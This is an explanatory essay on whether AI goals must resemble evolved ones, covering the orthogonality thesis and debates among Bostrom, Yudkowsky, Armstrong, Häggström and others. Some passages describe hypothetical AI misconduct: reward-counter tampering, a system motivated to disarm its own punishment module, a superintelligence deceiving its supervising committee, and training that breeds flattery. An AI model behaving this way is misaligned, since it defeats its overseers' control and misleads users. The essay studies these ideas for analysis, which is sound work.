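# The space of possible goals and the narrow set that evolution produces

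## Goals, natural selection and the claim

Natural selection has left living creatures wanting a fairly short list of things: food, safety, mates, offspring, and status among their own kind. People can easily describe objectives that are not on it. For about twenty-five years, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that an artificial mind could pursue one of those other objectives as steadily as an animal pursues food.

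Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an alien's motives could be much closer to ours than those of a machine that humans built. Because the alien evolved, even someone who knows nothing else about it can make decent guesses about what it wants. It would probably have motives related to food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predators, reproduction and protecting its young. If its species is social, it might also resent free-riders and care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Its only basic goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

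Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the old pulp magazine covers on which a giant insect-like monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably never asked why a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would find her attractive. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking. Someone who assumes that a machine will want to survive or to rule may be making the same mistake, depending on how the machine got its goals.

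### Some terms

An *objective function* is a rule that scores outcomes. A satnav that ranks routes by driving time may choose a different road from one that ranks them by tolls, because the two use different objective functions. Describing an agent by an objective function means saying that it behaves as if it were seeking high scores, whatever goes on inside it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the heat at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and the air conditioning at 74. It steers the room towards 73 without any picture of a comfortable room. A mind with goals, by contrast, compares the world as it is with a picture of the world it desires, and picks the action that it predicts will bring the desired world about.

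A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, as a person might play the piano with no one listening. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. In Yudkowsky's example, a driver opens the car door to get into the car, and gets in to drive to work. This distinction makes it hard to infer an agent's final goals from its behaviour. A machine whose final goal is to count grains of sand would have reason to guard its power supply, because it couldn't count without power. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would mostly find survival useful in this way. A machine could therefore act much like an animal without sharing any of the animal's final goals.

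*Goal space* is the set of all objective functions an agent could have, under a stated way of describing outcomes. Its size depends on that description. For example, if a goal is a target setting on a thermostat whose dial runs from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius in half-degree steps, the goal space has 41 points. Adding a humidity dial with ten settings increases this to 410, even though the room has not changed.

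*Fitness* is the expected contribution of a heritable trait's bearer to later generations. A moth whose colouring hides it on the local tree bark will on average leave more young than a conspicuous one, so selection favours that colouring whether or not the moth wants anything. A *proxy goal* is a goal that was correlated with success under past selection or training but is distinct from that success. The taste for sugar is the usual example. Sweetness was a good sign of energy when people's ancestors were eating fruit, but a diet drink satisfies the taste and supplies almost no energy. The person who enjoys it wants something sweet and need not want calories or descendants.

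### How a creature or a machine comes by a goal

Natural selection, a human designer and a training algorithm all pick points in goal space, and they pick by different criteria.

Natural selection acts on the results of what past organisms did. To show how this shapes goals, Yudkowsky imagines a universe whose creatures are little adding machines, and in which reaching the number 67 helps them reproduce. When one of them meets 62 it adds 5, when it meets 63 it adds 4, and when it meets 65 it adds 2. It looks as if it is aiming at 67, but when it meets 61 it adds 8 instead of 6. The machine has a set of separate reflexes that accumulated one at a time, and its ancestors never acquired the right one for 61. Yudkowsky calls such creatures "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers", a phrase he takes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. On this account,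 the *evolved goals* of real animals, meaning the final goals that selection has given them, are proxies for fitness. They also tend to centre on the animal that has them (its own food, its own children), because selection acted mainly on individuals.

Designers choose goals intentionally. Unlike natural selection, they can look ahead and choose a goal that never benefited any ancestor. But they can install only goals they know how to specify. Bostrom thinks this favours simple goals, and he expects sand-counting to be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values. Designers also explore only part of the space of possible goals, because engineers mostly modify earlier designs and build what somebody has a use for.

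A training algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of an AI system until its outputs score well, and often several goals would score equally well. Suppose a cleaning robot trains in a house where all the dirt happens to lie on dark rugs. It might learn to seek dirt or to seek dark rugs, and either goal would earn the same score there. Which one emerges depends on the *inductive bias* of the method, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Training and natural selection both select by results, so both can produce proxy goals. But nothing in the robot's training has to reproduce or stay alive, and people decide what earns the score.

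### The map of minds

Much of this discussion relies on the idea of a "space of possible minds", a phrase that comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". As the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) summarizes the paper in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman rejected both a sharp line between things with minds and things without, and a smooth continuum from one to the other. Sloman held that the space has many discontinuities, and he wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain the differences by how the minds work. He follows the same plan in a later work, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, where he asks what requirements different sorts of minds meet and calls each set of requirements a niche. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) credits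 the phrase to Sloman and includes in the space the animals of this planet, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

Sloman's aim was comparison. In 2001, Yudkowsky used the gap between evolved minds and others to argue about what machines would want. He asks the reader to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A human's blood races and hands form fists before any thought occurs. A young AI has no such reaction unless somebody builds it in, and it might conclude only that it had better not stand there next time. To invent hitting back, it would have to work out that the human acted on purpose and meant to damage it, and that a return blow would change how people behave later. Evolution assembled the human instinct piece by piece, and Yudkowsky argues that instincts that complex do not appear in source code by themselves. He argues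 the same about selfishness. Selection gave minds goal systems centred on their owners, so an AI without one has not renounced or suppressed anything.

This argument is strongest against people who assume that retaliation or self-regard comes automatically with intelligence. It is weaker where a machine could pick up human habits in another way, and Yudkowsky mentions one. He writes that a real AI would have read through archives of the internet and found thousands or millions of hints that humans punch back. He treats these hints as a source of knowledge about people, but a system that learns by imitating what it reads could go much more easily from knowing what people do to doing it.

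The map comes from *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A tiny circle in one corner holds all humans, a slightly larger one holds all biological life, and the rest of the map holds minds in general. Around the map is a still larger space of optimisation processes. Natural selection belongs in this outer space because it produces intricate machinery but is not a mind. In another diagram from the same year, Yudkowsky drew humanity as a dot inside an ellipse of minds that are smarter than people but still recognisably people. A region around the ellipse holds whatever those minds might grow into.

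Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> possible designs. A claim that all minds share some property then has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has the property gets as many chances to be true. The entry rightly adds that we can still ask what most minds are like. The number of designs matters only if they differ in ways that affect the property in question, and some properties, such as using energy, would be common to all of these minds if anyone built them.

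This map also leaves the question about goals open, because it shows minds. Yampolskiy proves that possible minds are infinite in number by taking a mind with a favourite number, copying it, raising the favourite number by one, and repeating. The proof works, but the resulting minds could all want much the same things. Bostrom's version also relies on anatomy. He imagines the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side, so alike that an observer might not know whose was whose, though he grants in a footnote that differences which look small can have large effects. A huge variety of possible minds makes a huge variety of goals more plausible, but the variety of goals still has to be argued for separately.

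In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added real machines to the picture in *The space of minds*. He treats animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, and explains its position by the pressures that produced it. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, and selection gave them strong drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction, along with fear, anger and disgust. Many also live in groups, so they spend much of their brainpower on alliances, bonds and enemies. He also lists curiosity and play.

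Different pressures shape language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, in a process Karpathy calls "commercial evolution". Most of their training is imitating human text. Developers then reward them for solving sets of problems, which Karpathy thinks gives them an urge to guess what the task is and collect the reward. Companies also test versions on large numbers of users and keep those that bring people back, which he expects to produce flattery and a craving for approval. He adds that an animal may die if it fails at any one vital task, whereas a model can be very bad at counting the letters in a word and still remain in use.

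Karpathy's post is short and reports no measurements. It infers traits from the pressures that should produce them, and the example of the adding machine that encountered 61 is a reason to be cautious about such inferences. The pressures he describes also push in different directions. Rewards for solving problems have no obvious link to hunger or rank, but evolved creatures wrote human text about what they want, and Karpathy himself says that language models remain rooted in it. Language models are therefore not a clear case of "first contact" with non-animal intelligence.

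### Three claims

The picture of the dot and the large map can support at least three claims. The *possibility claim* is that highly intelligent agents with goals far from evolved ones could exist. The *size claim* is that evolved goals fill only a small part of goal space. The *likelihood claim* is that the AI systems people actually build will tend to have goals far from evolved ones.

The first two pages of Bostrom's paper contain something close to all three claims. He says that an artificial mind need not care about food or reputation (possibility), that human minds form a tight cluster among all possible minds (size, or nearly so), and that simple, alien goals would be easier to build than human ones (a step towards likelihood). He separates possibility from likelihood. His *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any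 final goal, is about logical possibility, and he warns in a footnote that it does not make any particular goal easy to install.

Neither the possibility claim nor the size claim entails the other. If the goal space contained only a hundred goals and evolution had produced ninety-five of them, the size claim would be false, but the possibility claim would still be true if an intelligent agent could hold one of the other five. Conversely, goals that have never evolved might outnumber the rest a million to one, even if no highly intelligent agent could hold any of them.

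The step from size to likelihood also fails because goals are not picked at random. There are 11,881,376 possible five-letter strings, and English uses only some thousands of them as words. A reader who opens a novel still expects words, because novelists do not choose letters at random. An inference from "most possible goals have this property" to "the goal we get will probably have it" is a *counting argument*, and it needs a premise about how the goal is chosen. It also needs a *measure*, a way of assigning weight to regions of goal space, because without one "most" has no meaning. Yampolskiy remarks that the minds human engineers have designed also occupy only a tiny region of the space. The size of the space does not determine how far that region is from the one evolution produces.

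If somebody builds a highly intelligent system with a goal far from any evolved one, we can safely infer that the possibility claim is true.

The claims therefore require different kinds of evidence. One sound construction of a strange and capable agent is enough to establish the possibility claim. Refuting it requires a general argument that intelligence brings certain goals with it or rules others out. Testing the size claim requires mathematics, once someone has fixed how to describe and weight outcomes. It also requires observing animals and people, since evolved goals might be more varied than the short list suggests. The likelihood claim depends on the processes that make AI systems, so the relevant evidence includes experiments with artificial learners and measurements of the models that companies have trained. It also depends on whether competition among such systems would select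 for survival and growth as it did among animals.

Where a machine's goals come from can matter more here than the fact that it is a machine. Bostrom gives the example of a high-fidelity digital copy of a person's brain, which might keep that person's motives if neither the copying nor any later enhancement corrupted them. The copy would then be an artificial mind inside the human dot.

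## Whether any goal can be joined to high intelligence

The possibility claim rests mainly on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could exist with nearly any combination of intelligence and final goals. He calls the two orthogonal because, like axes at right angles on a graph, either can vary without the other. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which excludes good judgement about which ends are worth having. Several objections to the thesis depend on whether intelligence should be defined this way.

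The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or the processing power to let the goal guide its decisions. A mind that can modify itself and badly wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false when read literally, and he adds stranger cases. An agent could not function if it needed five planets' worth of material to write down its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal was. Armstrong excludes goals like these, along with goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal, which would include counting sand.

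### Hume and the man who ignores Tuesdays

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot make anyone act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal. This would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind will form certain beliefs, perhaps about right and wrong, that change its final goals.

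Philosophers still disagree about Hume's view, so Bostrom offers three ways the thesis could be true without it. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh any motivation its beliefs produce. An agent might be highly intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or someone might build an efficient planner so alien that it has nothing that works like a belief or a desire. Bostrom doesn't show that any of these is true of a real system, but the thesis is about what could exist, so only one of them needs to be possible.

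Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental appointments for Tuesdays. If being rational requires having sensible goals, then the thesis is about something narrower than rationality.

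### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong begins with AIXI, an ideal planner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically but that nobody could build. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so that simple explanations count for more. For each course of action, it multiplies the reward that each program predicts by that program's weight, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. The reward is a number supplied from outside the calculation, so replacing a reward for paperclips with a reward for rescued kittens would leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

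AIXI covers fewer goals than it seems to. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website for AI safety research, Yudkowsky points out that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework it to pursue the creation of huge diamonds in the world. An AIXI rewarded for paperclips has the reward as its goal, and would tamper with the paperclip counter if that brought more reward. Yudkowsky doesn't regard this as a refutation, since the thesis is that for each goal some possible agent has it, which doesn't require any particular design to work for every goal.

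Armstrong then asks whether such agents could exist in our universe. He imagines asking an AIXI-like super-agent to design a machine that runs on ordinary resources and accomplishes the super-agent's goal. If it succeeds, that machine can exist, even though its designer can't. Anyone who thinks no such machine could exist for some goal must accept the surprising conclusion that a human society would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal, even with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years. A rich society that set out to achieve the goal directly would also have to fail, since Armstrong counts the society itself as an agent.

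Armstrong defines having a goal very loosely, as reaching similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that standard, a society that makes paperclips because somebody threatened it has making paperclips as a goal, though most people would say its final goal was to survive. The argument does show that an intelligent agent can work effectively toward strange outcomes, but it is weaker evidence about what the agent would want for its own sake.

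Armstrong's second step concerns human-level AI that people could build. If the design has a separate slot for a utility function (a function whose expected value the agent tries to maximise), the builders can put in whichever one they like. Many designs, including neural networks and human brains, have no such slot, so Armstrong offers other methods. Builders could copy any goal that any human has ever had, including those of saints, serial killers, self-cannibals and "instinctive accountants". They could build an agent whose only aim is to frustrate the plans of another person, living or dead. They could also use the fact that people will do many things as a means to an end that they would never do for their own sake. A person threatened with a gun will fill in forms, walk dogs or push buttons in any order. Armstrong proposes building a similar threat into a single program, in which a simple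 module checks progress towards the goal and punishes the intelligent part when progress stalls.

In that last design, the clever part has a strong reason to disarm the gunman. Armstrong addresses a similar problem in his third step, which covers machines more intelligent than any human. He suggests that a committee of human-level AIs could supervise a superintelligence and keep it working on the chosen goal, but he admits that this fails if the superintelligence can trick or seduce any committee.

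In his better argument for this step, he imagines an *Oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. Suppose someone connects it to an ordinary, human-level AI that wants paperclips. The ordinary AI asks the Oracle how many paperclips each available decision would produce, and picks the one that produces the most. The combined system is a superintelligent agent that makes paperclips. A critic who denies that this could work has to claim that nobody could build an Oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

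Armstrong argues against two views. The first, *convergence*, is that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. The second and weaker view, *incompleteness*, is that there are large categories of goals no such machine could have. His arguments work much better against convergence, which would have to happen even if designers foresaw it and did everything they could to stop it. He grants that they work less well against incompleteness, and that for machines people could build, he has made the thesis more likely without proving it.

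### From answering a question to acting on the answer

The Oracle illustrates a more general argument, which does not depend on AIXI. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special trouble working out how to earn the money. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for plans that would produce many. They would also remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it led to better factories. Because these are ordinary factual questions, Yudkowsky concludes that an agent could ask them and act on the answers without anyone paying it.

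He distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form says that if people could work out how to achieve a goal, then some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not have a convoluted design, be inefficient or be blind to anything about itself. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would face only the difficulty of making them. The strong form would be false if, for example, such an agent had to be slightly less intelligent to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, while an agent paid to make them could have any level of intelligence. Both forms exclude goals that no agent could pursue effectively, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

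In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book of that year. It begins with a conversation between two birds whose species evolved to feel that a nest is correct only when it holds a prime number of stones, such as thirteen but not nine. The male bird is sure that aliens with wrong nests and no sense of humour would eventually see what they were missing and fix themselves, since this would be so easy for a civilisation that had reached the stars. The female bird replies that such aliens might well want to change, but asks why they would pick those exact changes. An alien could learn to calculate which jokes birds find funny, but the calculation would not make it enjoy them as birds do.

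Their next example, after birds, is small titanium cubes. A person who urgently needed to sell such cubes to feed a family would keep making them even though cubes are boring. The part of that person's mind that works out how to make cubes could exist in another mind, where its output would directly control action. That mind might answer every question on an ethics exam correctly and still choose whatever led to the most cubes.

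This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a clever machine would find a dull goal too stupid to pursue. But it assumes that the planning machinery would still work without the rest of the person. The cube-maker is competent partly because she is curious, gets bored with methods that don't work, and worries about what her customers think. Yudkowsky answers that an agent can do research because research leads to more paperclips, and that if we can see that curiosity would help, so can the agent. That is plausible for a mind that is already very capable, but less obvious for one that still has to become capable, because it would have to explore before it knew how exploring would help.

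### One kind of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal when "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They object to combining this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, to conclude that such AI could destroy humanity. In their view, the conclusion doesn't follow because the premise is about general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, while the thesis is about the instrumental kind.

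Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think a machine could threaten humanity only if it could think as broadly as the general does. A program that represents only a chessboard will never plan to seize the power grid. But a machine that can think that broadly should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, as humans sometimes do.

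Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to people who worry about AI, the program might realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet in their account it apparently never thinks that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it would have the first two thoughts but not the third.

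Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider all of these thoughts without concluding that they are true. For example, the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The program's only standard for "better" is "leads to more wins at Go". By that standard, it is false that keeping a promise is better when the number of wins stays the same, so the program rejects the proposition because it reasons well.

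Häggström's account of reflection works the same way. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Because its goal hasn't changed yet, it judges both options by how many paperclips they would produce, so making paperclips nearly always wins. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier.

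That answer protects the thesis partly by definition. Any agent that abandons its goal after reflection counts as having had a different goal all along, so no observed change of mind could count against the thesis. Häggström admits some circularity here, since he assumes that stable final goals of this sort are possible. Müller and Cannon rely heavily on the fact that humans revise their goals. Häggström suggests that we do so because we don't know clearly what we want, or may not have final goals at all, and he compares the single-minded machine to a heroin addict who robs his own mother. The human example therefore shows that intelligence can go with changeable goals, but not that it must.

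Someone could also rescue Müller and Cannon's point by reserving the word "intelligent" for agents with reasonable ends. Yudkowsky replies that the label wouldn't change what a paperclip maximiser could do. The possibility claim requires only that a highly capable instrumental system could have any goal, and Müller and Cannon grant this.

### Agents that change their own goals

Häggström accepts one kind of exception. Suppose a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds. But if the maximiser changes its own goal to ecosystem preservation, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

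*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes when bargains of this kind make sense. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) Usually three conditions hold: the agent expects to do better by its old goal if it changes, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see what its goal is. For example, suppose two agents get nothing unless they agree on how to split $100. An agent that has visibly rewritten itself to find anything below $80 unbearable will probably get $80, but if both agents have done this, neither gets anything. An agent might also make itself hate breaking promises so that others will trade with it.

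Changes to an agent's goal can go badly wrong. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and to build trust each changes its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their current goals, the extra thumbtacks would outweigh the loss of all paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It chose both changes because each was an improvement by the goal it had at the time.

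Bostrom had already listed some reasons for an agent to edit its own goals, including trust between agents. Another reason he gave, which doesn't depend on other agents, is to save storage. An agent may delete part of a goal if that part takes up a lot of space and is very unlikely to affect any decision.

How much this weakens the thesis depends on the agent's environment. Miller and colleagues think their examples refute the "strong" claim that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, which differs from Yudkowsky's strong form. They do not dispute that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence would last in some environment, and they say the full thesis applies to an agent far more powerful than everything around it. But they expect fierce competition to eliminate nearly all of an agent's original goal, which is an argument about selection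 as much as about intelligence.

### Moral truth as a destination

Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is right and do it, but this depends on three claims, which Häggström together calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that knows it must act on it. Philosophers dispute each claim, and if any of them is false, the paperclip maximiser could keep pursuing its goal, even if it agreed that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments.

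The last part is probably the most important. Bostrom notes that even if moral facts would motivate every fully rational being, a superb planner could lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who denies that high intelligence can be joined to any goal would have to find a hidden flaw in the paperclip maximiser. The maximiser might predict with great accuracy everything humans would say about morality, and then any lack of true understanding would make no difference to what it could do.

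None of this proves that the tall order is false. Häggström is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, and he accepts that it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon. Even if it were true, the machine's goals might not resemble evolved ones. He cites a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that considers what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. A machine that obeyed it would have strong reasons to convert as much matter as possible into the arrangement that holds the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are nowhere near that arrangement. The machine's intelligence would then have determined its goal, contrary to the orthogonality thesis, but that goal would still be very far from food, mates and children.

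Häggström takes from Armstrong a useful way to lay out the alternatives, which is to treat an agent's goal as a point that can move through goal space as the agent learns and revises, and ask where the point can come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it can rest almost anywhere. If the tall order is right, there is only one resting place. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of resting places, each surrounded by a region from which goals drift towards it. Designers could then choose where the machine started, but they couldn't choose any goal they liked. None of the arguments so far rules out this middle case. Armstrong's reply to convergence is weakest here, because a designer who wanted a goal between two resting places might be unable to keep the machine's goal there. It is also possible that the point never settles.

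### Values that depend on beliefs

The two-axis picture assumes that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which should improve as intelligence rises, and values, which stay the same. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that real agents do not divide this way, and that much of what is inside them does not fit cleanly into either category.

Taylor argues that what an agent values, or at least the form its values take, changes with its intelligence. In textbook decision theory, an agent has consistent preferences and maximises expected utility. Doing this exactly takes far too much computation in a complex world, so a limited agent's values will generally be messier. For example, an agent might prefer apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. A trader could charge it a little for each swap until it had the fruit it started with and less money. Very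 intelligent agents should tend to lose preferences like these.

A related difficulty is that goals depend on concepts, and learning changes concepts. Someone who lives to please the god of a volcano and then studies geology has to decide what that goal now means, if anything, which they can't learn from geology. Taylor similarly argues, about people's influence on advanced machines, that human values would need to be translated into the machine's terms and that the translation would differ from the original.

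This seems right about many agents, and it is a good reason to distrust the graph as a description of how minds develop. It is less of a problem for the weak form of the thesis. Consistency rules out the circular preference for fruit, but an agent can consistently want either apples or paperclips. Some goals may also survive new knowledge better than others. Paperclips will probably still be recognisable after a revolution in physics, but honour might not be.

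### The search that no computer could finish

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes an argument that would count against even the weak form. He holds that values direct an agent's attention. An animal sees dangers and opportunities directly, without first building a neutral model of everything around it and then working out what matters. An intelligence without built-in values would have to examine every possible consequence of every action, and it would never finish. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the *frame problem*.

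Heylighen illustrates the point with chess. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, there are 30<sup>60</sup> lines of play, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He also calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers. He concludes that an agent which judged everything by one utility function could never cope with the real world, and that the paperclip maximiser is therefore no threat.

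The arithmetic is correct, but chess is an awkward example for his argument. Chess programs have one fixed goal and no drive for food or company, and for many years they have played better than the best humans without listing 30<sup>60</sup> lines.

A traditional chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead, gives each position it reaches a rough score, and skips most of the possibilities. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that one of the opponent's 30 possible replies to another move wins the program's queen. It can reject this second move without checking the other 29 replies, because one good reply is enough to make the move bad. AlphaZero, one of the game-playing programs that Müller and Cannon describe as superintelligent, learned which moves were worth examining from the results of games it played against itself. The same method worked for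 chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

These chess programs have something like the filters Heylighen describes, since they treat a queen as more valuable than a pawn. But the filters all serve the goal of winning. If the rules changed so that each player was trying to lose pieces, the same methods could learn different filters. The example supports his claim that an intelligent agent needs a sense of what is relevant, but it undercuts the further claim that this sense has to come from a variety of values independent of the agent's main goal.

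Heylighen discusses such shortcuts and grants that more computing power greatly improves play at chess. But he argues that shortcuts depend on the particular problem, while the real world has no fixed rules and no complete list of things that can happen. A paperclip factory might suffer from rust, termites, lightning, nesting birds or meteorites. A program with only one goal could never list every obstacle, let alone plan for each combination.

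Human manufacturers can't list every obstacle either, but they still make paperclips. A planner needs a plan that works well enough, or better than its rivals' plans, not the best possible one. The explosion of possibilities is also at least as much of a problem for good goals. A machine with the goal of protecting every living creature would have to deal with termites and lightning too. For this objection to work against strange goals in particular, a critic would have to show that efficient shortcuts exist for protecting life but not for making paperclips, as Yudkowsky points out in response to a similar idea.

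Heylighen could fairly answer that the people who run paperclip factories have many values, and that nobody has yet shown him an agent with a single simple goal and a human's competence in the open world. A chess program doesn't qualify, because it is competent only at chess. Training a machine on human writing may even be the only practical way to give it a broad sense of relevance, in which case it might also pick up some human values. That would limit how people can build such machines, but it would not make intelligent machines without human values impossible.

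### Possible, at unknown odds

Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubts even the possibility claim. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals can survive reflection in powerful systems with limited resources. For example, a system that retrains itself may be able to properly check only goals that depend directly on its sense data. This limit would be incompleteness in Armstrong's sense. It would exclude many goals, possibly including those friendly to humans, but still allow very strange ones.

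The arguments for the thesis show that certain agents can exist, but not how likely they are. For example, wiring an Oracle to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips shows that such an agent is possible, but not how often one would arise. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend the thesis, make a similar point in *If Anyone Builds It*, where they say that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

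Readers often take the orthogonality thesis to claim more than it does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people move from "an unfriendly AI is possible" to "an unfriendly AI is likely" or even "almost certain". The name adds to the confusion, since many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll by the essay's author, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly affected the answers, but the confusion looks real.

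The essay also quotes a comment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He asks why we should expect to hit the target unless we have a specific reason to think we'll be sampling from an extremely tiny part of an enormous space. In his question, building an AI amounts to drawing a goal more or less blindly from goal space, whereas Armstrong describes a particular team, with its own methods and purposes, that aims at a narrow target and may miss.

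## How goals are counted, and what the count can show

Robert Miles describes an extremely tiny part of an enormous space but gives no sizes. To put a number on it, we have to decide what counts as one goal and how much weight each goal gets. These two decisions matter enormously, which is easy to check in a small invented world.

Suppose twenty yes-or-no features describe everything about an outcome. Five of them concern things that natural selection made animals want: whether the agent has eaten, is unhurt, has a mate, has living young, and has the respect of its group. The other fifteen concern things that mean nothing to an animal, such as whether there are more than a million paperclips or whether a certain nest holds a prime number of stones. Twenty features allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, different outcomes.

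A goal here is a set of acceptable outcomes. For example, an agent that wants only to have eaten accepts the 524,288 outcomes in which it has eaten and rejects the other 524,288. Each of the 1,048,576 outcomes can be either acceptable or unacceptable, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible goals, or about 10<sup>315,653</sup>.

An agent that cares only about the five animal features treats two outcomes alike if they differ only in paperclips. The five features have 32 combinations, so its goal needs only 32 marks, and there are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, goals of this kind. They make up about 10<sup>−315,643</sup> of the total, a fraction that would begin with about a hundred pages of zeros if written as a decimal.

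This count has very little to do with evolution, though it looks like overwhelming support for the size claim. Goals that depend only on paperclips, stones and any three other features are exactly as rare. Nearly all possible goals have no pattern. A typical one accepts one outcome, rejects another that differs only in the number of paperclips, and continues like this a million times without following any rule. Fewer than one goal in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of marks, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. It is hard to see how an animal, an engineer or a training algorithm would ever arrive at a goal that has no such shorter description.

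The result also depends on how we define a goal. If a goal is a ranking of all the outcomes from best to worst, with no ties, there are about 10<sup>5,857,669</sup> goals. None of them depends only on the five animal features, because a ranking without ties must put one outcome above another even when the two differ only in paperclips. This definition therefore makes the share of evolved goals exactly zero.

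### Different functions, same goal

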